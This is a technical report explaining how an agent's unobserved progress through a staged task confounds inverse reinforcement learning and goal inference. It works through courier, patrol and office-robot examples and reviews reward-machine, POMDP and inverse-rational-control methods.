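# Hidden task-progress memory as a confound when inferring agents' goals

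## What does it mean to infer a goal from behavior, and where does memory come in?

Goal inference means working out what an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) is trying to achieve from what it does. People do this when they watch one another, biologists do it with animals, and machine-learning researchers have built algorithms for it, mostly under the name inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is harder when a task has stages, because the agent's next move depends on which stages it has finished, and an observer often cannot see that.

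Suppose a courier has to collect a parcel from a pharmacy at the west end of a street and bring it to a clinic at the east end. The courier joins the street at a junction in the middle. Someone watching the junction sees the courier ride west, then leaves, and may well conclude that the courier has business with the pharmacy and none with the clinic. Someone else who arrives ten minutes later sees the courier ride east and may well conclude the reverse. The courier's goal was the same both times, but by the second sighting the parcel was in the courier's closed bag.

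### States, policies and rewards

Formal work on the problem calls the agent's situation at each moment a state, and what the agent does there an action. For the courier, the state might be a position on the street, and the actions "ride west" and "ride east". A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function represents the goal by assigning a number to what happens. If the goal is simply to reach the clinic, arriving there earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process, combines states, actions and a reward function with the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next state and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, whatever path led there.

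Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) loosely describes the task as observing a policy computed from an unknown reward function and finding a reward function as similar as possible to the original.

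Doing this requires an assumption about how rewards turn into actions. The simplest is that the agent always takes a best action. People make mistakes, however, so many algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, one that chooses better actions exponentially more often, but not always:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over every available action b. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. β sets how closely the agent follows these values. If two actions are worth 1 and 2, an agent with β = 1 takes the better one 73 percent of the time, and an agent with β = 3 takes it 95 percent of the time. As β approaches 0, that figure approaches 50 percent. The usual reference for this model in IRL is Ramachandran and Amir (2007), *Bayesian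 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which combines prior knowledge with the agent's actions to give a probability distribution over reward functions. A third common assumption, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for varied choices and leads to a formula of the same form.

Even a perfect view of the policy does not single out one reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) still starts from this ambiguity and looks for a reward for each state-action pair.

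That choice of form is typical. In standard IRL, the policy depends only on the current state, and the reward depends only on that state, the action and sometimes the next state. Some versions also let the policy depend on the time step when a task has a fixed end, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. But the time step doesn't show progress, since of two couriers at the junction at 10:15, one may have the parcel and the other not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) drops the assumption that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed, in order to model people who are still learning. The courier, however, turns a different way on the second pass without having learned anything about the street. When behavior depends on earlier actions, the usual remedy is to count those actions as part of the state,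 which *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) also recommends for fitting models of animal behavior into reinforcement learning.

Economists met a related problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that also infers preferences from sequences of decisions. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the best policy in a Markov decision process generally picks one definite action in each state, yet people in the same recorded state choose differently. Economists explain the difference with a hidden variable. The full state is a pair (s, ε), where s is what the analyst records and ε collects private influences that only the agent sees. An agent that always makes the same choice given s and ε can therefore look random to an analyst who sees only s, without being careless. If ε follows a particular bell-shaped distribution,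 the extreme value distribution, the apparent choice probabilities take the same exponential form as Boltzmann choice.

The economists' derivation requires the private influence ε to take a fresh random value at every step, one that may depend on the current recorded state but not on the previous ε. Staged tasks can violate this condition. For example, a courier's knowledge that the parcel is in the bag lasts until the delivery and pushes every choice along the way in the same direction. An analyst who fits the Boltzmann formula to positions alone therefore treats a lasting, orderly influence as noise that is redrawn at each step.

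### Tasks with stages

A reward function over positions cannot express the courier's real goal, because arriving at the clinic is worth something only with the parcel, and the position is the same with or without it. Planning researchers call such rewards non-Markovian, and they are common. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a care robot rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

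The remedy is again to enlarge the state, often only slightly. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that if only the first achievement of a goal earns a reward, one extra bit recording whether the goal has already been achieved is enough. In their two-state example, the agent earns a reward the first time it enters the second state and never again. The equivalent ordinary decision process has four states, two copies of each original state, and only one of the four carries a reward.

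A reward machine can organize this extra information into a finite set of task stages, with rules for moving between them and rewards for doing so. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines the machine as having a starting stage, a rule that gives the next stage from the current stage and the events that have just occurred, and a rule that gives the reward for each move. A separate labeling function picks out the events, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office", from the state of the world. Each stage is called a node to distinguish it from a state of the world. The paper's opening example, delivering coffee to an office, needs two nodes. In the first, the agent earns nothing and moves to the second when it gets the coffee. In the second, it earns a reward for delivering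 the coffee.

The courier's machine has the same structure, with a "collect" node and a "deliver" node. Having the parcel in the bag is a subgoal, an intermediate result that the agent must reach to complete its task. A product state combines the state of the world with the current node. The reward again depends only on the present product state, so the methods for ordinary decision processes apply again. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, conclude that an agent can act optimally with a finite memory, and that the same strategy needs no memory once the node is part of the state.

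Suppose the pharmacy is one step west of the junction and the clinic one step east, delivery earns 1 and ends the round, γ is 0.9, and the courier is Boltzmann-rational with β = 20. If the courier already has the parcel, riding east delivers it at once, which is worth 1. Riding west first delays delivery by two steps, which reduces its value to 0.9² = 0.81. If the courier doesn't have the parcel, delivery takes three moves starting west and five starting east.

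| Product state | Value of riding west | Value of riding east | Chance of riding west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, "collect" node | 0.81 | 0.66 | 96% |
| Junction, "deliver" node | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2% |

An observer who records only positions, and pools one decision from each stage, expects the courier to ride west 49 percent of the time. Over world states, the courier therefore looks indifferent between the two ends of the street, or close to random, although the same courier is almost perfectly consistent over product states. This problem differs from degeneracy, where the true reward function is among the candidates but the observer cannot tell which one it is. An observer who considers only rewards over positions has left the true goal out of the candidates.

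*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a longer example, in which an agent on a four-by-four grid must patrol four rooms in a fixed order. From the same cell, the agent may head for different rooms, depending on which room it visited last. Nothing in the rooms changes after a visit, so the record of progress exists only in the agent. The courier's progress, by contrast, also has a physical record in the bag, which an observer could see if the bag were transparent.

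Reward machines include ordinary rewards as a special case, since a machine with a single node can express any reward function that depends only on the present. Standard IRL corresponds to this case, where there is no progress to remember. A finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, so it can represent a delivery round of three fixed addresses but not a bonus that depends on the exact number of parcels ever delivered.

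Research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and research on history-dependent rewards developed separately. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the name "inverse reinforcement learning" to Stuart Russell in 1998 and the older "inverse optimal control" to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Ng and Russell gave the first formal treatment of IRL in 2000, and wanted to use it both to learn skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. History-dependent rewards came from planning. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, wrote them as formulas of temporal logic, a language for statements about what has happened and when, and gave an algorithm that converts the result into an equivalent ordinary decision process. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to show a learning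 agent the structure of its task, so that it could learn the parts separately. None of this planning work was about observing another agent. Shehab and colleagues combined the two lines by asking what an observer can learn about a reward machine from behavior alone, when the agent has access to its node and the observer does not.

### What the observer may be missing

An observer can lack several kinds of information, and studies of goal inference do not always distinguish them. One kind is information about events the observer did not see. The person who arrived late at the junction did not see the stop at the pharmacy, but a street camera would have recorded it.

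Another is what the agent itself does not know. The courier may be unsure whether the pharmacy has opened yet, and ride past to check. The formal description of such uncertainty is the belief state: the agent's probabilities over facts about the world that it cannot see. After each action a and each new observation o, the agent revises its old probabilities b into new ones b′ by the rule

b′(s′) ∝ ω(s′, o) · Σ_s p(s, a, s′) b(s)

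The sum is the probability of ending up in state s′, given where the agent thought it was. ω(s′, o) is the probability of observing o in that state, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Methods for agents with partial information mostly deal with hidden knowledge of this kind.

Progress memory is the part of an agent's internal state that records which steps of its task are done. In a reward machine, each node is one value of this memory. A courier with full knowledge of the street, the opening hours and the traffic still has to keep track of whether they have collected the parcel. This report is about progress memory, which is easy to confuse with either of the others.

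An agent acts on its memory of its progress through a task, which can differ from what happened. A courier who forgets having collected a parcel from the pharmacy rides back for it, even though an observer with a complete film of the round would have predicted that the courier wouldn't return. The observer also can't tell from the film alone which events count as steps in the task. A visit to a bakery on the way may have been part of the job or a stop for breakfast.

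Progress memory and belief are harder to separate. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear in either a red room or a blue one, and that can see only the room it is in. The agent's memory is a reward machine with four nodes: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the red room, and a cookie in the blue room. The second node records both a finished step (the button has been pressed) and a belief (the cookie could be in either room). Because the same memory can hold both, we have to check what a node represents to tell which it records.

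Hidden progress memory is a confound in the sense that it is an unseen cause of behavior that an observer mistakes for a difference in goals. (This is looser than the statistical sense, in which a confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.) Suppose two couriers with identical instructions reach the junction together, and one turns west while the other turns east because only one of them has already been to the pharmacy. An observer who assumes that behavior depends only on position and goal will conclude that the couriers have different goals, since their positions are the same.

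## How does unseen progress make one goal look like another?

An observer who cannot see an agent's progress has to assume something about it, and a wrong assumption can make good evidence support the wrong goal. Two examples, both small enough to work out by hand, take place in an office like Officeworld, a simulated grid with a coffee machine, a mail room, an office and four lettered rooms. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) describes Officeworld's standard tasks, which include delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and patrolling the rooms in order.

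### A courier that may already have the mail

A robot courier is carrying coffee, and its mail compartment is closed. Its goal is either G1, "deliver coffee", or G2, "collect mail, then deliver coffee", and an observer initially considers them equally likely. The observer sees the robot take three steps toward the office. Under G1, the robot takes each step with probability 0.9. Under G2, the probability is also 0.9 if the robot has already collected the mail, but only 0.1 if it hasn't, because it would usually go to the mail room first.

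If the observer assumes that the robot has just started, the three steps have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under G1 and 0.1³ = 0.001 under G2. The posterior probability of G2 (its probability given the steps) is then 0.001 / (0.729 + 0.001), or about 0.001. The observer is now almost certain that the robot doesn't want the mail, even though the robot may already be carrying it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, doesn't let the observer pick one level of progress and ignore the others. The probability of the steps under each goal is a sum over everything the robot may have done before:

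P(G | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(G) · Σ_m P(m | G) · Π_t P(aₜ | sₜ, m, G)

Here m is the robot's progress memory when the observer starts watching, and P(m | G) is the probability of that progress if the goal is G. Π_t multiplies the probabilities of the n observed actions. m stays constant in the formula because the robot doesn't pass the mail room during the three steps. If progress can change while the observer watches, m becomes a sequence of nodes, and each term also includes the probability of moving from one node to the next.

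Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a robot with goal G2 has already collected the mail. The three steps then have probability 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.365 under G2, and the posterior for G2 is 0.365 / (0.729 + 0.365), or about 0.33. If the observer is certain that a robot with goal G2 would already have the mail, the steps are equally likely under both goals and the posterior stays at 0.5.

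| Chance that a G2 robot already has the mail | Posterior of G2 after 3 steps | Posterior of G2 after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh start) | 0.001 | 0.0000000003 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If q is the chance of earlier progress, shown in the left column, the odds of G2 against G1 after n steps are q + (1 − q)/9ⁿ. These odds cannot fall below q, however long the robot keeps heading for the office. Assuming a fresh start sets q to zero, which lets the odds fall toward zero. Even a 1 percent chance of earlier progress makes G2 about eight times as probable after three steps as it is under a fresh start.

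The observer can infer something about progress from the steps. If q is 50 percent, a robot that has goal G2 and takes these three steps has the mail with probability 0.3645 / 0.365, or 99.9 percent. But the observer still needs some basis for choosing q. An observer who looks in at a random moment might set q to the share of a G2 round that the robot spends on the last leg. An observer who saw the robot leave its dock a minute ago can safely set q to zero if the mail room is five minutes away.

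### A patrol that looks like a coin toss

Suppose an agent guards two rooms, one to the left of its dock and one to the right. It returns to the dock after each visit and always leaves facing the same way, so an observer can't tell from its position or heading which room it visited last. After checking one room, it is due to check the other, and it turns toward that room on 95 percent of trips. Over many trips, it turns left half the time and right half the time.

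A memoryless observer who assumes Boltzmann choice can work backward from these frequencies. Dividing the formula for one turn by the formula for the other and taking logarithms gives

log(π(left) / π(right)) = β · (Q(left) − Q(right))

Rawat and Rust give the same relation for economists' models and point out that choices reveal only the differences between values. For the patrol, the left side of the relation is log 1, which is zero, so the observer concludes that either the agent values the two turns equally or β is zero and the agent moves at random. But if we sort the same turns by stage, the log ratio is +2.94 when the left room is due and −2.94 when the right room is due, which means the agent strongly preferred almost every turn it made.

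A good fit does not show that the inferred reward is correct. Rawat and Rust note that the reward log π(a | s) reproduces any observed choice probabilities perfectly, whatever the true reward was. For the patrol, this reward assigns log 0.5 to both turns and predicts the frequency of left turns exactly.

Hidden nodes are easier to detect when the observer can see the agent's rewards. Hyde and Santos work them out from reward conflicts, where the same visible move between states earns different rewards on different occasions. In IRL the observer can't see rewards, so a hidden node shows up only as mixed choices in the same visible state, which ordinary carelessness would also explain.

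In a standard neuroscience task, rats alternate between the left and right arms of a T-shaped maze, running up the same central stem each time. Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023), in *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*, review evidence that some neurons fire differently on the stem depending on where the rat has come from or where it will go next. The rat's surroundings and movements at that moment don't account for the difference. The same situation arises when engineers train robots on human demonstrations. *Chronos* (2026) describes pairs of histories that end in the same observation but require different actions, because the demonstrator is in a different phase of the task in each.

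### The recurring errors

In the courier example, an observer who doesn't know the agent has finished a subgoal can think the agent isn't interested in it. The more directly the agent moves on to the next step, the less it seems to care about the finished one.

In the patrol example, the observer mistakes a staged goal for indifference or noise. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured how badly a reward learned this way performs. Memarian, Xu and colleagues simulated an aerial vehicle that had to visit several types of region in a set order, learned rewards from demonstrations, and tested the resulting policies in ten new environments. Policies from memoryless IRL completed the three tasks 0.2, 2 and 0.3 percent of the time. When the state included the stage of the task, the success rate was 95 percent on the easiest task and 96 percent on the hardest.

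This comparison is somewhat uneven, since the method with stages also learned from the demonstrator's answers about which sequences complete the task. But a simpler method that only added four bits of memory, one for each type of region already visited, reached 93 and 89 percent on the two easier tasks. It reached only 11 percent on the hardest task, which ends with a second visit to the first type of region. Memarian and colleagues attribute this to the repeated subgoal. All four bits are already on during the last leg and stay on when the task is finished.

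Observers can also mistake waiting or backtracking for a goal. Suppose a robot has handed in a request at the mail-room counter and is waiting for the clerk. The office is one move away, and the observer believes that arriving there earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing at the counter forever for a reward of r per step is worth r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r. A memoryless agent that makes no mistakes would stand there only if 10r were at least 1, so an observer who assumes the robot is such an agent must wrongly conclude that standing at the counter earns at least 0.1 per step.

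Backtracking causes a similar problem. In a world without chance events, an agent that always takes the same action in the same state can't leave a state in a new direction when it returns, so it repeats the same loop forever. So if a courier rides west through a junction and later rides east through it, an observer who assumes the courier has no memory must conclude that the courier made a mistake or changed goals from the pharmacy to the clinic.

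In February 2017, Steinhardt and Evans gave an early warning about such errors in a blog post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A model is misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities it includes. They wrote that an observer may misunderstand an agent's available actions, information, or long-term plans. They didn't list progress memory separately, but it falls partly under information and partly under plans. In one of their examples, a person walks to a cafe that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes the person knew this would infer that they wanted a walk. In another, a person keeps forgetting passwords, and the algorithm may infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

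Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One version of their algorithm assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was confident that she valued the finished task less than the effort of doing it. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned almost to where it had started, because it now explained the whole sequence as noise. Steinhardt and Evans attributed the delay to procrastination, and a version that allowed for procrastination never became confident that she didn't care. But Alice would have behaved the same way if she had been waiting for a colleague to send figures she needed. The delay would then come from the stage she had reached in the task, and an algorithm that allowed only for procrastination would misread it too.

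### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Extra data normally reduces error, but here it can make the observer more confident in a wrong answer. If the observer assumes the courier is starting fresh, each further step toward the office multiplies the odds against G2 by nine, so after ten steps they are about 3.5 billion to one.

For the patrol, an observer who treats the turns as independent would calculate a standard error of about 2/√n for the log ratio after n turns, which is 0.2 after 100 turns and 0.02 after 10,000. With more turns, the observer becomes more confident that the log ratio is close to zero, but its true values in the two stages are +2.94 and −2.94.

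In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a related result for unlimited data. They studied learning people's preferences from pairwise comparisons when some hidden context affects people's answers but isn't an input to the learned model. Fitting a Boltzmann model to such comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. The ranking therefore reflects how often people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it.

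Their theorem covers one-off comparisons, but we can apply the same reasoning to a single choice point in a staged task. Suppose a guard's round consists of two checks of the right room and one of the left. Going right when the right room is due is worth 1 more than going left, and going left when the left room is due is worth 100 more than going right. A guard who always follows the round goes right two times out of three, so the fitted model ranks right above left, even though going left is worth about 33 more on average. A rare step that the whole task depends on can therefore look like something the agent avoids.

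In a snapshot of many agents, those that act differently may have different plans or may be at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare such snapshots to opinion polls that question different people each week. If support for a candidate rises by 2 percentage points, a pollster cannot tell whether 2 percent of voters switched to her or 6 percent switched to her and 4 percent switched away.

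Watching one agent for longer may not reveal its goal if the observer judges models by how often they predict the next action. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could do worse if it had a few small mistakes about how the work leads to the result. The difference would become obvious if a shortcut appeared, because the person would take it, while the first model would predict more boring days.

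When Giles and Chan's algorithm wrongly assumed that a demonstrator who was still learning had a fixed policy, it barely raised the probability of the correct answer above the initial 4 percent. It did worst on the earliest demonstrations and better on later ones, because the demonstrator gradually settled into the behavior that the algorithm expected. A patrol never settles in this way, so waiting for its behavior to stabilize doesn't help.

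Keeping the turns in order does help. A memoryless model that predicts each turn with probability 0.5 gives ten alternating turns a probability of about 0.001. A model with two nodes, which starts unsure of the current node, gives them a probability of about 0.30. The observer could have collected the same ten turns in both cases and discarded their order in one. But a short window of recent history is not always enough. As *Chronos* points out, the window has to contain everything the demonstrator's decision depends on, and a step the agent finished an hour ago may lie outside it.

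Rohin Shah writes in an introductory note to the post by Steinhardt and Evans that having only short-term data would not be a problem for someone who had the entire human policy. This is true if "policy" means the history policy, which *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) defines by the agent's behavior given the whole sequence of visible states so far. Action probabilities for each position would not be enough, because the patrol's complete policy of that kind is an even split at the dock. Even the history policy can be consistent with several reward machines, and telling some of them apart may require an experiment.

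### What researchers have said since 2017

Later work has mostly examined other mistakes about the agent. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which cites the 2017 post, studies observers who are wrong about the options an agent had. In a review of the field, Skalse and Abate say that this mistake can be catastrophic. They also report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the model of human behavior was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. But Skalse and Abate believe that little research has examined how much misspecification IRL can tolerate.

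When several rewards fit the behavior equally well (degeneracy), an observer can at least list them. A misspecified model can make the observer confident in a single wrong answer, as in the courier example when the observer assumes a fresh start.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model of behavior leads to only a slightly wrong reward, and analyzes small changes in the observed policy. The change from hidden progress can be large. The patrol turns left 95 percent of the time at one stage and 5 percent at the other, so the pooled figure of 50 percent is 45 percentage points away from both. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a fixed policy as a typical assumption. This assumption holds for the patrol over product states but not over positions alone.

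An observer might be able to infer the hidden part of an agent as well as its goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried this for another hidden influence, people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world. In simulations, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from people with such beliefs, but it learned accurate rewards once the researchers had estimated the beliefs from behavior on tasks with known rewards. A single known task was not enough to determine the beliefs, because everything a person did on it could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target.

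Progress memory raises the same danger, because an observer who can assume any earlier progress can make a staged goal fit whatever the agent does. If the robot heads for the office, the observer can assume it already has the mail, and if it heads for the mail room, the observer can assume it still needs the mail. The observer should therefore assign probabilities to the stages before looking at the actions, as the sum in Bayes' rule requires, rather than choose the best-fitting stage for each goal afterward.

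*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes human demonstrators as "inevitably non-Markovian", because they draw on earlier actions and unrecorded information even when they try not to.

### When there is no confound

Unseen progress causes no confusion if the observer knows the stages of each candidate task and has seen every relevant event since the start. The algorithm in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses this condition. The observer sees the sequence of labeled events, such as getting coffee or reaching the office, that preceded each action. For any candidate reward machine, the observer starts at the first node and applies the machine's transition rules to each event in order. This gives a single node for each action, so the sum over progress has only one term.

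Suppose the observer had watched the robot courier from the beginning and seen it take three steps toward the mail room, collect the mail, and take three steps toward the office. If each step toward the mail room had probability 0.9 under G2 and 0.1 under G1, the odds for G2 would be 729 to one. The steps toward the office would leave these odds unchanged, because by then the route is the same under both goals.

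Even a complete film of the agent isn't enough to infer its progress if the observer doesn't know which events count as stages, or if the agent's own record of them is wrong. The observer also has to know where the task started, because a patrol interrupted yesterday may resume today at the second room.

There is also no confound if the agent's progress is visible in the world, as it would be with a transparent mail compartment. It would also be visible if a patrolling agent switched on the light in each room it checked and switched off the light in the other. The visible state then determines the node, so ordinary IRL can use a reward that depends only on that state, provided the observer records the compartment or the lights as well as the agent's position.

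## How do methods for agents with partial information treat memory?

An agent that cannot see everything around it has to remember what it has seen, so IRL for such agents already deals with a hidden memory. These methods reconstruct what the agent knows about the world, which is a different kind of record from its progress through a task, so they can handle hidden progress only if the observer already knows the stages of the task.

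The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds observations to an ordinary Markov decision process. After each action, the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state but may not reveal it. Its best action can depend on everything it has done and observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The agent can use the belief state instead of the full history, because the belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing an action. This works because the reward in a POMDP depends only on the current state and action.

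### Memory as a controller or a belief

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) adapts earlier IRL algorithms to POMDPs. It considers two cases, which differ in what information the observer has.

In the first case, the observer is given the expert's policy as a finite-state controller. This is a set of memory states, each with one action to take and a next memory state for each possible observation. (Choi and Kim call the memory states nodes, but they need not be stages of a task.) The agent remembers only its current memory state.

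In one of their test problems, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a reward of 10. Each time the agent listens, it loses 1 point and hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two, the agent is 97 percent sure the tiger is on the left, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. The expert therefore listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. Its controller needs five memory states, one for each possible difference between the left and right counts: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

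The observer looks for a reward function that makes the expert's controller the best possible. This requires

V(n, b) ≥ V′(n′, b)

for every memory state n, every belief b at which n is the best memory state to be in, and every memory state n′ of every other controller. V(n, b) is the total discounted reward that the expert can expect from memory state n with belief b, and V′ is the same quantity for the other controller. Each inequality is linear in the unknown rewards, which makes it easy to solve, but there are infinitely many of them. Choi and Kim therefore check only beliefs that the expert reaches and controllers that differ slightly from the expert's. In one problem, testing every one-step change would have meant about 4.6 quadrillion alternatives. A theorem from POMDP planning allowed them to change the response to one observation at a time, which left 3,260.

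A reward that passes these tests can still fail the full condition, and usually many rewards pass. Choi and Kim pick the passing reward that gives the expert's choices the largest total advantage over the alternatives, with a penalty that favors rewards that are zero in most places.

To use this method, the observer must know the whole controller, the effects of each action, the probability of each observation, and the agent's initial belief. That is realistic for some engineered systems. Choi and Kim give the example of a spoken dialogue system whose designers wrote the policy by hand but don't know what reward function would produce it.

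In the second case, the observer has records of the expert's actions and observations. The observer can use the belief update to calculate the expert's belief at every step, so it doesn't need the controller. The algorithm guesses a reward, computes the best policy for it, compares the result with the expert's behavior, and adjusts the guess. The observer still has to know how the world and the expert's senses work, and what the expert observed. Someone watching the courier from a window can see where the courier rode, but not whether the courier could read the sign on the pharmacy door.

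Choi and Kim judged a learned reward by how much true reward its best policy earned. With the controller available, this policy did as well as the expert in four of five problems. In the fifth, where a rover used a noisy sensor to choose which rocks to sample, the policy earned 13.4 less than the expert's 21.1. With 2,000 recorded trajectories instead, policies from the two better versions of the algorithm matched the expert in the same four problems and earned between 17.8 and 20.6 in the rover problem.

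A learned reward can produce a policy as good as the expert's and still misrepresent the expert's goal. In the Heaven/Hell problem, the agent knows its own position but not which of two places is heaven, worth 1, and which is hell, worth −1. A priest elsewhere on the map can tell it. The learned reward gave 1 for individual moves along the expert's route, first to the priest and then to heaven, which made gathering information look like something the agent wanted for its own sake. If the agent already knew where heaven was, the true reward would give it no reason to visit the priest, but the learned one would still reward the trip. The observer had a correct model of the agent's beliefs, so the error came from degeneracy, meaning that more than one reward fit the expert's behavior, and the selection rule picked a misleading one.

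### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

A neuroscientist watching an animal has no access to its controller or sensory input, and the animal may misunderstand its surroundings. Inverse rational control is a method for this situation. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) assume that animals choose the best actions according to their own model of the world, which can be wrong. They call such behavior rational but not optimal, and try to recover both the animal's rewards and its model.

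They use φ for the parameters of the real world, which the experimenter knows, and θ for the agent's rewards and assumptions, which the experimenter wants to find. The probability of the recorded states and actions is

P(s, a | φ, θ) = Σ_o Π_t p_φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) · ω_θ(sₜ, oₜ) · π_θ(aₜ | bₜ)

apart from a constant for the first step. The first factor is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ. The second is the probability that the agent then observes oₜ, and the third is the probability that it chooses action aₜ given its belief bₜ. An agent with parameters θ would form that belief from its observations and actions up to that point. Because the experimenter doesn't know the observations, the formula sums over every sequence that the agent might have received (for continuous observations, the sum is an integral). It has the same form as the sum over progress in Bayes' rule, with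 beliefs in place of finished steps.

Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to act well for any θ within a chosen range. Starting from a guess for θ, they then repeatedly draw 50 samples of what the agent may have observed and adjust θ to make the recorded actions more probable. An earlier paper with the same title, by Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), used only the most likely observation at each step, which is simpler but ignores uncertainty about what the agent observed.

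Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop there. The ground has no lasting landmarks, so the agent must estimate its position from its apparent motion. Their estimates from 500 trajectories, one per firefly, closely matched the agent's true parameters. Each trial had a single stage, and the agent needed memory only to keep track of where it was relative to the target.

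The simulated agents also belonged to the family of models that the method searches. Daptardar and colleagues point out that with real data, finding a best-fitting model does not show that the animal belongs to the family. They add that inferring an agent's rewards and assumptions together is generally ill-posed, meaning it has no unique answer, and becomes solvable only if the observer restricts the possible models enough.

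Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, measured how much it helps to model the agent's beliefs. They assume the researcher sees the agent's movements but not its observations, beliefs or motor commands. The next movement then depends on the entire visible past, even though the world's state and the agent's belief together form a Markov process. They therefore keep a probability distribution over the agent's belief and update it after each movement. For each of four tasks, they simulated agents with 100 sets of parameters and 50 trajectories per set, and compared their method with a maximum causal entropy method that does not model the agent's partial view.

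| Task | Median relative error with beliefs | Median relative error without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 1 means the estimate is off by as much as the true value. The parameters include movement costs and the noise in the agent's senses and muscles, so part of the gap comes from noise parameters that the simpler method was not designed to estimate.

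In another of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a target in a room with one light, and it sensed its position less accurately the farther it was from the light. Being in the light was not part of its goal, but it went there first to find out where it was. Both methods inferred the target correctly. The method without beliefs also wrongly inferred that the agent wanted to be in the bright part of the room, while the method with beliefs correctly attributed the detour to poor vision.

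Kwon and colleagues compare inverse rational control to theory of mind, the human ability to work out what others believe and want.

### Two reasons to remember

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* distinguishes two main reasons why an agent needs memory. The first is that part of the world is hidden, so the agent must combine past observations to choose well. In the tiger problem, for example, the agent has one goal throughout and counts growls only to locate the tiger. The second is that the task has stages, so the agent must remember how far it has got. The paper's warehouse robot, for example, repeatedly travels between a pickup point and a drop-off point, and it must remember which comes next even if it always knows which cell it is in.

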